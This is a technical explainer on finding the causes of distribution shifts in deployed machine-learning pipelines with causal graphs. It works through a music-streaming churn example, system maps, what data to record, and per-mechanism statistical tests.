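# Finding the Cause of Distribution Shifts in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems with Causal Graphs

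## Why the source of a shift matters

A distribution shift is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed machine-learning system handles. Engineers detect one by comparing a reference window, an earlier period that they take as normal, with a current window, the later period under diagnosis. Software can compare the windows automatically, but the right response depends on why they differ, and a person usually has to find that out, which often takes days.

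*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset to work through the case of a music-streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. One of the model's inputs, or features, is listening activity, which a data pipeline computes by joining a table of subscribers to a log of what they played. If recorded activity falls one week, people may be listening less, or the identifiers in the two tables may have stopped matching for some subscribers, so that the join finds no songs for them and the pipeline fills in zeros. A real fall in listening raises the true rate of leaving, because people who listen less are more likely to leave, but a failed join doesn't affect that rate. The service may need to retrain the model if listening has really fallen, or repair the pipeline if the join has failed.

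Less listening is an external change, meaning a change in the people, events or conditions that the data describe. The failed join is an internal change: a change in the system's own code, configuration or data handling, whether or not anyone intended it. An unwanted internal change is a fault, and a fault that makes recorded feature values differ from the true ones, as this one does, is a recording fault. (A badly chosen threshold for sending out discounts would be a fault too, but it would leave the features correct.)

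### One drop, two causes

In a hypothetical reference window, 200 of every 1,000 subscribers are inactive. Of these, 40% leave, compared with 5% of the 800 active subscribers. In one version of the current window, listening really falls and 600 subscribers are inactive. In another, people listen as before, but the join fails for a random half of all subscribers, so 400 active subscribers are recorded as having zero listening.

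| Per 1,000 subscribers | Reference window | Listening falls | Join fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly inactive | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Recorded as inactive | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Leave | 120 | 260 | 120 |
| Rate of leaving among those recorded as inactive | 40% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Rate of leaving among those recorded as active | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Recorded activity is identical in the last two columns, so a model that learned the reference rates predicts 260 departures in both. That prediction is correct if listening fell, but more than double the true figure if the join failed. In that case, 400 satisfied listeners may get a discount meant to stop them leaving.

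Let X be a subscriber's true listening activity, X* the recorded activity, and Y whether the subscriber leaves. The model receives only X*. An external change can alter P(X), the distribution of listening, or P(Y | X), the chance that a person with a given level of listening will leave. If a rival service halves its price, people who listen as much as before may start to leave, which changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). A change in P(X) alone is usually called covariate shift, and a change in P(Y | X) is usually called concept drift.

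The failed join changes neither. But an analyst has only the recorded values, and once the outcomes come in, subscribers with zero recorded activity leave at a rate of 16.7% instead of 40%. This looks like concept drift because P(Y | X*) has changed. The group with zero recorded activity used to contain only people who had stopped listening, and now it contains 200 of them and 400 people who are still listening.

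Retraining is a common remedy for concept drift, but here it would do harm. A model retrained on the broken data would learn that zero activity means a 16.7% risk. After someone repairs the join, it would score truly inactive subscribers at less than half their real risk. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describe the same problem at Meta. In their example, the sound does not work in an app release, models retrain on the corrupted audio features, and their performance diverges again after engineers restore the sound. They add that engineers often take longer to find and fix such a bug than the time between retrainings.

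In the external case, retraining is not always needed. If only P(X) changed and the model's estimates for inactive subscribers were already good, its predictions are still right and the worse outcomes it predicts are real. Retraining helps if the reference window held too few inactive subscribers for the model to fit them well, or if P(Y | X) has also changed.

### Mechanisms and the causal graph

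A causal graph puts this reasoning into a form that a computer can work with. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, without cycles. The example needs three variables and two arrows:

X* ← X → Y

True activity causes recorded activity, and it also affects whether the subscriber leaves. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes, or its plain distribution if it has none in the graph. The joint distribution of all three variables is the product of their mechanisms:

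P(X, X*, Y) = P(X) · P(X* | X) · P(Y | X)

The same holds for any number of variables. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, write the joint distribution as the product of P(Xj | PAj) over all variables Xj, where PAj is the set of direct causes, or parents, of Xj. In their definition, a mechanism change replaces some of these factors and leaves the rest unchanged. A fall in listening replaces P(X), and the rival's price cut replaces P(Y | X). The failed join replaces P(X* | X). In the reference window, recorded activity always equalled true activity, but now an active subscriber has a 50% chance of being recorded as zero.

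P(Y | X*), the quantity that misled the analyst, is not among the factors. One has to compute it from them:

P(Y | X*) = Σx P(Y | X = x) · P(X = x | X*)

The last term, the distribution of true activity behind a given recorded value, depends on both P(X* | X) and P(X). After the join fails, only a third of the recorded zeros belong to inactive people, which gives 1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 5% = 16.7%, the figure in the table. Because the term also depends on P(X), an ordinary change in listening habits can change P(Y | X*) if recording is already imperfect, even when nothing has broken and people's reasons for leaving are the same.

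This calculation relies on there being no arrow from X* to Y. If the service sends discounts to subscribers whom the model flags, and the discounts work, then recorded activity affects whether subscribers leave, through the prediction and the discount. The graph then has to include that path.

The approach assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay fixed, a property often called modularity. *Causal Discovery from Changes* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) expresses this assumption by treating each variable together with its direct causes as an autonomous physical mechanism. Modularity is easy to believe for the streaming service, since a mismatch of identifiers in a database does not change anyone's taste in music. Several mechanisms can still change at once. For example, an outage may lose a day of logs and also drive customers away, and both changes then need to be found. Budhathoki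 and colleagues also assume that the arrows stay the same between the windows, which a redesign of the pipeline could easily violate.

The assumption makes the search for a cause shorter, provided that the factors follow the arrows. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, point out that in a factorisation that ignores cause and effect, a single physical change can disturb many terms together. The three variables above also satisfy

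P(X, X*, Y) = P(X*) · P(Y | X*) · P(X | X*, Y)

which is just as valid as probability theory. The one broken join changes all three of its factors. An engineer who tested them would find three things wrong and no indication of which to fix.

### What a drift alert leaves open

Most drift monitors compare the distribution of one variable at a time and raise an alert when the difference between the windows passes a threshold. In the terms above, they test P(X*), which depends on every mechanism upstream of X*. Recorded activity can shift because the join failed, because people listen less, or because more young people have subscribed while each age group listens as it did before. The role of age is an example from *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which would attribute the last of these shifts only to the mechanism behind subscribers'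 demographics.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a change in one variable's mechanism spreads to the distributions of its descendants, the variables reachable from it by following arrows, even though the descendants' own mechanisms stay the same. When the join breaks, the activity count shifts, and so do the predicted risk, the number of discounts and every weekly average that the pipeline computes from the count. Each of these may trigger a separate alert.

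At a large company, a model can have so many anomalous features that the cause of a performance drop is hard to find. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues describe an Instagram model with more than 10,000 features whose performance had dropped significantly. The problem went undiagnosed for several days because most of the features had at least one anomalous statistic. A tool helped by grouping correlated features and ranking the groups by how abnormal they were. Many features in the top group had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

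Ranking alerts by size does not solve the problem either, because the size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. In the table, the share of subscribers with zero recorded activity rises from 20% to 60% under either cause, so every drift statistic that uses X* alone is the same, even though the model's predictions are right in one column and badly wrong in the other. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues note that an unimportant feature can become entirely null or garbage, usually without affecting accuracy. A failed join that blanks out a whole group of columns may do less harm than a short delay in updating one feature the model relies on heavily.

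*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, gives an example in which three different causes would produce the same alert. The input data for a shop's model show a drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a change in a table's format, together with out-of-date features, may have corrupted the input, which calls for a repair.

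Some failures trigger no input alert. If the rival service halves its price and listening habits stay the same, X* does not change, and the model keeps giving low scores to people who are about to leave.

### How engineers find causes now

Engineers mostly diagnose failures in deployed models by hand. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022. Many of them put alerts on every feature and every prediction, and then had more alerts than they could use; one engineer estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. At one company, engineers new to on-call duty shadowed a colleague until they knew the patterns. To diagnose a bug, engineers typically split the data by customer group and looked for where the errors were concentrated. "Basically there's no surefire strategy,"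 one of them said of debugging without labels. Past experience was little help because most bugs were one of a kind. One was a corrupted default for missing values, and another was a feature that had lacked half its contents for a long time before anyone noticed.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants in five of the groups had no systematic overview of how data flowed through their systems. One participant described "a pretty busy two weeks" of tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the intake of source data. Another team discovered after a few months that one of its filters had been discarding a quarter of the data. By contrast, a team whose workflow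 software drew a graph of its data transformations could see from the graph which filter had reduced its sample.

Teams in these sessions already keep much of the evidence needed to find the cause of a shift, such as versions of code and configuration, but they do not connect it to their alerts, so someone has to notice that a new configuration and a sudden shift share a date. For external causes, engineers ask business analysts whether a campaign or a supply problem could explain what they see, and few record the answers in a form that software could use. None of the participants used causal graphs of the data-generating process in production. These findings come from what participants at a small number of organisations said about their work, not from observing it, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

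Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Identifying and fixing a problem in a running system took one to two days for 44% of them, and between three days and more than a week for about 40%. The question covered slow responses and overloaded servers as well as shifts in data, so the times for shifts alone could be shorter or longer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 94 academic and industry sources, found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating. The most frequently reported difficulty, found in 31 sources, was isolating a root cause across the components of a pipeline. Merging multiple alerts from a single failure also remains an open problem.

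### The order of a diagnosis

An engineer on call has to find out which team's part of the system is responsible, which component within it, and whether something outside could explain the shift instead. With a causal graph, the work goes in this order:

1. Draw the graph, including both the pipeline and the people and events that its data describe. In a large system this may take a layered map, with a separate view for each team's part.
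2. Test which mechanisms differ between the reference window and the current window.
3. If several differ, divide the observed change among them, for instance with Shapley values, which average each mechanism's effect over every order in which the mechanisms could have changed.
4. Trace each changed mechanism to a table, a job or a release, or to an event outside the system.
5. Settle the doubtful cases, where the recorded data fit a recording fault and a real change equally well.
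6. Choose the repair by how much performance it would win back, which often means estimating performance before any labels arrive.

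## Drawing the graph of the pipeline and its surroundings

In the graph X* ← X → Y, the single arrow from X to X* represents everything that happens between a subscriber playing a song and the model receiving a number. In a working system, that includes tables, joins, averages and releases, and an engineer who has to repair one of them needs to see them separately. Much of that detail can come from the software, but people who know the business have to supply the part of the graph that describes subscribers and the events that affect them.

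### A dataflow program as a causal graph

Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs*, argue that the graph of a dataflow program can serve directly as a causal graph. They have in mind flow-based programming, a style from the 1970s in which isolated steps exchange data only through declared connections. Anyone who writes such a program draws its dataflow graph in the process. To read it causally, treat each stream of data as a variable. Its direct causes are the streams that enter the step that produces it, and the step is the mechanism:

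Xj := fj(PAj, Uj)

Here fj is the computation, PAj the input streams and Uj any remaining source of variation, such as random sampling inside the step.

An engineer doesn't need statistics to find the direction of these arrows, because altering the play log changes the weekly average, while overwriting the average leaves the log unchanged. She can also estimate the mechanism P(Xj | PAj) from matched inputs and outputs, without reading the code. The steps are isolated by design, so a bug in one changes only that step's mechanism. When modelling people or markets, we have to assume this modularity.

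Deriving a causal graph from a program's structure is an established idea. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (Siebert, 2022) covers 18 papers on locating faults, and 16 of them derive the graph from the program's control or data dependencies. Paleyes and colleagues want to extend this approach from single programs to systems of communicating services. *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems* (Paleyes and Lawrence, 2023) then tested the approach in five small experiments, and it identified the right component in each.

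### Where the graph stops being complete

Paleyes and colleagues make the stronger claim that such a graph is complete, with no hidden inputs, which removes the need for assumptions about hidden confounders (common causes that the graph leaves out). This is true almost by definition inside a system built entirely as dataflow, because each step can read only what its connections bring to it.

Paleyes and colleagues acknowledge that few systems use flow-based programming, and that under the usual designs developers have to reconstruct the dependencies with tracing tools that cannot guarantee a complete result. If a step reads a configuration file or fetches today's exchange rate from a web service, the graph has no arrow for that input. Paleyes and Lawrence leave open whether the method works on a graph that is only approximately right.

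The more serious limit applies even to a perfect dataflow program. The equations assume that the terms Uj are independent of one another. For input streams from outside the program, whether this is true depends on the world, and it is often false.

Suppose the streaming app has outages on 10% of days in the reference window and 50% in the current window. On a normal day, 70% of subscribers listen and 1% complain. On a day with an outage, 40% listen and 6% complain. Average listening then falls from 67% to 55%, and complaints rise from 1.5% to 3.5%. If the graph starts with the play log and the complaints table and omits the outage, two mechanisms have changed, and an engineer would look for two causes. If the graph includes the outage as a parent of both, only P(outage) has changed, while P(listening | outage) and P(complaints | outage) are the same as before. The graph without the outage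 also gets the joint distribution wrong. It treats low listening and high complaints as independent, each with a 10% chance, which implies that they coincide on 1% of days in the reference window, when they actually coincide on 10%.

The dataflow graph also starts from recorded data, so it leaves out true listening, X. A recording fault before that point, such as a phone app that stops sending play events, looks like a real fall in listening.

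### The map and its views

Researchers have mostly studied the two halves of the graph separately. Leest and colleagues surveyed 94 monitoring studies and sorted every use of background information by the part of the system it concerned, the kind of fact it was (a current state, a relationship, an expected property) and how people recorded it. Seven studies used a diagram of how the features and the outcome relate, ten tracked outside conditions such as the weather, and three traced data back through the steps of a pipeline. They found no shared structure connecting these pieces.

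ML System Maps, which Leest and colleagues proposed later the same year, are an attempt to supply one. They take the dataflow argument for the inside of the system and add the world outside it. A map has three kinds of variable:

- Data variables are what the steps of the system produce, such as a daily play count or a risk score.
- Modulators govern how a step turns its inputs into outputs. A model version is one, and so is the age of a table.
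- Real-world variables (Leest and colleagues call them random variables) are quantities like actual listening, which the system can observe only through data.

Ordinary causal arrows join variables of the same kind or run from a modulator to a data variable. A mapping relation has no direction and marks the same quantity where it appears in two views. A causal mapping can run from the world to the system, as in the measurement X → X*, or from the system to the world, as when a decision to send a discount leads to a subscriber receiving it. Either link can fail, because the activity feature reflects listening only while the data are sound, and the discount arrives only if someone delivers it.

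The graph has three kinds of view. The system view shows only the final output of each subsystem and is used to find the team responsible for the shift. Each subsystem also has its own view, which shows its intermediate steps and modulators and is used to find the component responsible. The environment view shows real-world variables and is used to check whether something outside the system explains the shift. Each view should include only what its purpose requires, and the arrows have to be consistent across views.

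For the streaming service, the easiest starting point is what each team hands to the next: the features, the risk score and the decision to send a discount. Breaking down each of these in turn gives the next three rows of the table. The last row comes from starting with the outcome, a customer leaving, and working back through its possible causes.

| View | Variables, in causal order | Modulators | Who maintains it |
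|---|---|---|---|
| System | activity, profile and payment features → risk score → discount decision | none | all teams |
| Data pipeline (activity) | play log, subscriber table → matched plays → daily counts → weekly average | join success, code version, table age | data engineers |
| Model serving | features as loaded → features as scaled → risk score | fetch timeouts, model version | machine-learning engineers |
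| Application | risk score → flagged subscribers → discount decision | threshold, budget, rule version | business teams |
| Environment | age, holidays, outages → listening → leaving; outages, prices, discount received → leaving | none | data scientists |

The last step is to join the views. The weekly average in the pipeline view is the activity feature in the system view, so a mapping relation connects them. Causal mappings run from listening to the activity feature, and from the discount decision to the discount received.

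Modulators make a diagnosis more specific. Let J record whether the join succeeded for a subscriber. If failures strike at random, then

P(X* | X) = Σj P(X* | X, J = j) · P(J = j)

The first factor is the same in both windows. In the failed-join example, only P(J = fail) changed, from 0 to 50%. Without J, an engineer can learn only that the recording of activity has changed somehow.

A new code version is harder to handle because it never ran in the reference window. We can find out what it would have done with the inputs from that window only if someone stored them in raw form.

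Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps on a simulated or live system. The notation also has at least one gap, because it allows no arrow into a modulator. For example, a surge of listening on a holiday could overload the software that processes play events, so that recent plays go missing from the counts. The external change would then cause the internal one, but the map would show them as unrelated.

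### Which outside causes to include

Variables that the model doesn't use can be worth tracking. People who select features often drop an upstream variable because a downstream one already carries its information. In their survey, Leest and colleagues point out that a change can still start at the dropped variable. In an example they invented, a team tracks the holiday calendar as data but only writes a note about a competitor's expected campaign, which it can't measure.

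Holidays are the easiest case because their dates are known in advance and subscribers cannot cause them, so the direction of the arrow is certain. But a reference window of a few weeks may contain no holiday, in which case it cannot be used to estimate P(listening | holiday). The same holiday a year earlier may be a better reference.

Service quality is harder to measure than the date, but it supplies far more evidence because it differs between subscribers on the same day. The date has only seven values in a week of data, even with a million subscribers. The service's own prices have a similar weakness. Unless the company raises prices country by country, it can't separate the effect of a price rise from that of anything else that began the same day. Rivals' prices usually go unrecorded, but they still belong on the graph so that engineers know people may leave for a reason the data cannot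 show.

The survey classifies causes from the monitored model's point of view, so a robot's broken wheel counts as part of the environment even though it is the robot's own hardware. By that rule, an outage that stops people from listening is an external change, although the company's own servers caused it, while an outage that loses play events is internal. One outage can have both effects, so the graph needs a separate arrow for each.

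Each added variable also makes it more likely that one will seem to explain the shift by chance. Naveed and colleagues list separating real shifts from seasonality and noise as an open problem in monitoring, and adding more seasonal variables doesn't solve it. A sensible minimum is to include any variable that could change two or more inputs at once, because leaving out a common cause can distort every later calculation.

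### How fine to make the nodes

In their experiments on the same kind of system, Leest and colleagues treat the whole population as one mechanism and divide only the pipeline, because they want to work out what each repair would gain and nobody can repair the population. A product manager who wants to know whether listening fell because of an outage or because the audience got younger would need to divide the population too.

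Coarse nodes take little work to draw, and each has a clear owner, but they can show cycles that the real pipeline does not have. Suppose a second model infers each subscriber's favourite genre from the play log, and the leaving model uses that genre as a feature. If the map has one node for the data pipeline and one for model serving, arrows run both ways between them. A map with a node for each step shows the path as play log → genre model → genre feature → risk score, which has no cycle. The survey describes processing pipelines as often circular, with predictions from other models feeding back into the features.

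Very fine graphs are hard for the methods to handle and for people to use. The graphs that Paleyes and Lawrence tested had at most 20 nodes, and they note that modern software can produce graphs with hundreds or thousands. Layered views help by keeping each graph small. It also makes sense to split a node when its parts would need different repairs or different people to repair them, and to merge features that a single operation produces. For example, a failed profile join removes age and country together, so separate nodes for them would produce two alerts for one fault.

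### Who keeps the map current

The teams listed in the table know their own parts best and are the first to hear about changes to them. But many faults cross from one team's part to another's. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, machine-learning teams repeatedly traced odd results to corrupted source data, stale tables or outdated settings that belonged to someone else. Decision rules were especially hard to map. One participant guessed that his organisation had a hundred times more rules than models, and another complained of "rules before us, rules afterwards, rules between us". Naveed and colleagues also list responsibility for failures that cross these boundaries as an open problem.

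A central team could keep the whole graph consistent, but it would learn of each change late. Leest and colleagues expect the separate teams to have reasons to take part. Downstream teams want to trace the faults that other teams cause them, and upstream teams want evidence when someone blames them. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens. Leest and colleagues also concede in the survey that simple rules of thumb may be enough in some settings.

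The subsystem views are the easiest to keep up to date, because software can generate much of them. The two focus groups that had such graphs got them automatically from dbt (a tool for building tables from SQL queries) and Luigi (a workflow scheduler). People have to build the environment view themselves, but they can do it gradually if whoever explains a shift then adds its cause to the view.

### What the system has to record

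A node is useful for diagnosis only if someone has recorded its values in both windows. For the pipeline, Leest and colleagues match six common failures with the record that would expose each:

| Failure | What to record | What to compare between the windows |
|---|---|---|
| A field stops arriving | a missing-value flag, set before the pipeline fills the gap | share of missing values where the join succeeded |
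| A join fails | a match flag for each row | share of rows without a match |
| A table is not refreshed | age of the table when the model used it | ages on the same day of the week |
| The event stream falls behind | delay between the last processed event and the prediction | delays at the same time of day |
| A lookup or conversion changes | raw inputs beside the computed features | outputs for the same inputs |
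| New code goes live | code version for each row | share of rows under each version |

The comparisons by weekday and hour prevent false alarms, since a table refreshed every Sunday is always older on a Friday. The missing-value flag works only if it is set before the pipeline fills the gaps with zeros, because afterward nobody can tell those zeros from real ones.

Raw inputs are the most versatile record. If the pipeline used to convert payment method 17 to "card" and now converts it to "other", an engineer can find the change by comparing stored raw inputs with their processed values, even if nobody logged it and the code is unavailable. Raw inputs also help when a company introduces a new release gradually, as many do, because an engineer can compare how the old and new versions process similar inputs while both are running.

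Investigators also need a record of the model version, the decision rules in force, the action taken, whether that action reached the subscriber, and the features exactly as the model received them. The original features matter because a data team may later correct a faulty table, and anyone who investigates from the corrected version will not find the fault.

Informal messages can be worth keeping too. In the survey's invented example, a new version of an app's logging software moves session length to a new field and leaves the old one empty for about 35% of events, so the feature code silently drops those sessions. A post in a chat channel announced the change, and a copy of the tables from before the rollout lets the team confirm the cause.

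The seven groups in the study by Leest and colleagues recorded symptoms more often than causes. Six tracked statistics of the model's predictions, and five tracked statistics of its input features. Only one tracked the age of its feature tables, and one kept versions of its decision rules.

### What tools supply, and at what cost

Current tools cover tables and columns well. Besides dbt and Luigi, TensorFlow Extended represents a machine-learning pipeline as a graph of components with versioned outputs, and the metadata catalogues DataHub and Amundsen track which data depend on which. MLflow, which logs training runs, accepts free-form tags but doesn't enforce their meaning, so other software cannot rely on them. In the survey, Leest and colleagues find these tools too tied to single runs or to data management to describe a whole system, and TensorFlow Extended has no built-in way to represent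 outside variables or the causal links between them.

Leest and colleagues write that feature stores and workflow tools commonly expose whether a join succeeded for a given observation and when its features were last computed. In the paper on system maps, Leest and colleagues call lineage at the level of single observations an open problem. These claims can both be right, because a flag for a failed join is only one extra column, while full lineage means recording which source rows produced a value and following them through every aggregation and on to the decision. Full lineage takes far more work because the subsystems run on different schedules and someone has to align their clocks.

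The three dataflow frameworks that Paleyes and Lawrence used let them recover the intermediate data or timings of each step. Seldon Core stores message streams, Node-RED has a profiling component, and SciPipe writes an audit file for every completed step. Keeping these records takes storage, and Paleyes and colleagues leave open how much. A team could instead keep dated copies of the source tables and rerun the SQL only when an alert needs explaining.

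Where full tracing is not feasible, Leest and colleagues suggest keeping summary statistics for each node, which takes even fewer resources. Separate averages for a step's input and output can show that both changed, but they don't preserve the matched pairs needed to estimate P(output | input). Following a random sample of subscribers through every table does preserve these pairs, as long as the fault isn't in the identifiers used to track the subscribers.

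Another company may run some steps of the pipeline. For example, the service might send support messages to a hosted language model that labels each one as a complaint or not, and the provider might update that model without notice. None of these works treats this case directly. The closest is *Decomposing Representation Drift via Interventions*, which treats a model's feature extractor as a node in a larger causal graph to separate drift caused by the environment from drift caused by updating the model. On a system map, the provider's model version would be a modulator of the complaint label, and the service can record it if the provider reports it. If not, the service can send the same few hundred old messages to the model every day. Because these messages stay the same, a change in their labels beyond the model's usual randomness means that the labeling mechanism has changed.

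### When decisions change later data

The map built so far contains a cycle. Listening affects the risk score, the score determines who gets a discount, and a discount may lead someone to start listening again. A causal graph cannot contain cycles, and Paleyes and Lawrence's method doesn't handle them either.

The remedy is to give each variable a date:

listening(t) → recorded activity(t) → risk score(t) → discount(t) → listening(t+1)

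A second arrow runs from listening(t) to listening(t+1), because habits persist. All arrows now point forward in time or stay within a week, so no path returns to its starting point. Leest and colleagues link periods the same way in their survey, with the actions of one period becoming external variables in the next.

The discount has to be in the graph because it can imitate a change in behaviour. Take the 200 inactive subscribers in every 1,000, of whom 40% leave. Suppose that this rate comes from a period without discounts, that a discount halves it, and that the service now begins to send discounts to half of the group. Then 40 of the 100 without a discount leave and 20 of the 100 with one, and the overall rate falls to 30%. In a graph without the discount, P(leaving | listening) has changed, which looks like concept drift. With it,

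P(Y | X) = Σd P(Y | X, D = d) · P(D = d | X)

and only the second factor, the service's own policy, is different. A model retrained on the new outcomes would score inactive subscribers as less risky. The service might then stop sending them discounts, and they would leave at the old rate.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review research on this effect, known as performative prediction, in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. They call a loop self-negating if acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome, as the discount does, and self-fulfilling if it causes that outcome. For example, a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest may cause the defaults it predicted. In the formal theory, the data distribution is D(θ), a function of the deployed model's parameters θ, so each new model can change the distribution.

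Giving each variable a date removes the cycle only if the time step is shorter than the loop. If subscribers receive a discount and respond on the same day, weekly data still contain the cycle. A discount may also affect people for months, in which case the graph needs arrows spanning many weeks, and estimating those effects requires long histories. Subscribers who leave disappear from later data, so the discounts also affect whose listening the service can still observe.

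Subscribers may also learn that inactive accounts get discounts, and some will then stop listening to get one. Fybish and Susnjak describe patients who similarly exaggerate their symptoms to qualify for follow-up care. If subscribers do this, the model influences people who have never received a discount, so the map would need an arrow from the model or its rules directly to listening.

The most direct way to learn what would happen without the system's actions is to withhold them from a small random group. The outcomes in that group give an estimate of P(Y | X, no discount). Two of the seven teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups did this. Two others could not because of regulation or the risk to the business.

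## Testing which mechanisms changed

With a causal graph and recorded data on its variables, an engineer can compare each mechanism between a reference window and the current window. Choosing these windows poorly can make a stable mechanism appear to have changed or hide a real change.

### Choosing the windows

The current window should start when the shift did. If the join begins to fail for half of all subscribers on a Wednesday and the window runs from Monday to Sunday, only five of the seven days contain the fault, and the failure rate appears to be 36% instead of 50%. A one-day window avoids this mixing but may contain too few rare events, such as cancellations. A window of several months contains plenty of them but probably also spans a few releases and a price change.

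People listen differently on Saturdays, so both windows need the same mix of days of the week, which is easiest to get by using whole weeks. Many unrelated things can change in a year, so an engineer who uses the same holiday a year earlier as a reference can also use a recent one. A mechanism that differs from both last month's and last year's is more likely to be the cause than one that differs from only one of them.

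Having many subscribers doesn't make up for having data from only a few days. With a million subscribers, the sampling error in one day's share of inactive people is about 0.04 percentage points, but a popular new album might move that share by one percentage point. A standard test treats the million rows as independent evidence, so it would report a change almost every week.

Comparing pairs of normal windows shows how often a test gives a false alarm. Suppose an engineer takes 40 pairs of past weeks with no known incident and runs a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time, or about twice. If she gets 12 alarms, the real rate is nearer 30%, and she should raise the threshold until only two pairs exceed it. Each mechanism needs its own threshold because some vary more than others from week to week. The two weeks in each pair should also be as far apart as the two windows in the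 real comparison, since slow changes in habits add up over time. Forty pairs are too few to set a threshold for one false alarm in a thousand.

### Testing one mechanism

Budhathoki and colleagues turn the comparison into a single statistical test. Put the rows from both windows into one table and add a column A, with the value +1 for rows from one window and −1 for rows from the other. Then, for each variable Xj, test whether

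Xj ⊥ A | PAj

which means that Xj is independent of A given its direct causes. If it is, then once we know a row's direct causes, the window it came from tells us nothing more about Xj, so the mechanism is the same in both windows. If Xj still depends on A, its mechanism changed. For a variable with no direct causes in the graph, this is an ordinary drift test.

We can also draw A as an extra node in the graph, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism changed. Testing which mechanisms changed then means finding which variables A points to.

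A chain of three variables shows how this differs from testing each variable for drift:

recorded activity → flag → discount

Suppose the service flags a random 90% of the subscribers recorded as inactive and a random 5% of the others, and sends a discount to a random 80% of those it flags. When the join fails, as before, the share recorded as inactive rises from 20% to 60%.

| | Reference window | Current window |
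|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 20% | 60% |
| Flagged | 22% | 56% |
| Sent a discount | 17.6% | 44.8% |
| Flagged, among those recorded as inactive | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged, among those recorded as active | 5% | 5% |
| Sent a discount, among those flagged | 80% | 80% |

Separate drift tests raise an alarm for each of the first three rows. The conditional tests raise one only for recorded activity, because the rules for flags and discounts are the same in both windows. This graph doesn't include true listening, so the test can't distinguish a failed join from people no longer listening, and other evidence is needed to do so.

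The test should condition only on a variable's direct causes. Budhathoki and colleagues criticise an earlier method that tests each feature given all the other features. Suppose activity is recorded correctly, but the service starts to flag 20% of active subscribers instead of 5%. The share of flagged subscribers recorded as inactive then falls from 82% to 53%. A test of recorded activity given the flag would therefore indicate a change in recorded activity, although only the flagging rule changed.

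### Kernel tests, many tests and small samples

When the direct causes take only a few values, as here, an engineer can compare the windows within each group of rows that share those values. Play counts and prices take too many values for that. Budhathoki and colleagues use a kernel-based conditional independence test, which measures the similarity between every pair of rows. It removes the part of Xj and A that the direct causes can predict, then checks whether rows that are still similar in Xj tend to come from the same window. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the change, so it can detect changes that a comparison of averages would miss. For example, if a fault sets half of all play counts to zero and doubles the rest, the average stays the same.

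The test takes a lot of computation. The similarity table for 10,000 rows has 100 million entries, so large windows usually require a sample of the rows or an approximation. The test also needs rows with similar direct causes in both windows. If every subscriber in the current window has zero recorded activity, nobody can check how the service now treats active subscribers.

Many pipeline steps don't need a statistical test. If a step is deterministic and the system has stored its inputs, a single row whose output differs from the earlier output for the same inputs proves that the step changed. Statistical tests are mainly useful for people's behaviour, steps with some randomness, and steps with unrecorded inputs.

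A graph with 50 mechanisms needs 50 tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged system would produce 2.5 alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so a total rate of 10% leaves 0.2%, or 0.002, for each. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the mechanism had not changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.002, and reports that mechanism and all those before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003 and 0.005 and the others are far larger, Bonferroni reports one changed mechanism and Benjamini–Hochberg reports three. Benjamini–Hochberg aims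 to keep the share of false reports below 10% on average, which suits an engineer who would rather check a working component than overlook a broken one.

Stricter thresholds make real changes harder to detect. Suppose each window holds 1,000 subscribers, 200 of them inactive, and the rate at which inactive subscribers leave rises from 40% to 50%. That difference is about twice its standard error, so a test at the 5% level detects it about half the time, and a test at the 0.1% level about one time in ten. With ten times as many subscribers, either test would almost always detect it. Each additional direct cause divides the same rows into more groups, so tests are weakest for variables with many direct causes. A result of "no change" may therefore mean only that there was too little data. With very large windows, the test detects changes too small to matter, so engineers should consider the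 size of a change as well as its p-value.

### Pooling the mechanisms that did not change

The test results also determine how to estimate the mechanisms for later calculations. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that two samples from the same distribution almost always give slightly different estimates. If the engineer fits every mechanism separately in each window, mechanisms that never changed will seem to have contributed to the shift.

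In the example, inactive subscribers might leave at a true rate of 40% in both windows, but at observed rates of 38% and 43%. Since they make up a fifth of all subscribers, this chance difference would look like a one-point rise in the overall rate of leaving. If the test finds no change, she can estimate one rate from both windows and set the mechanism's contribution to zero. Using both windows doubles the sample from 200 to 400, which reduces the standard error from 3.5 to 2.4 points.

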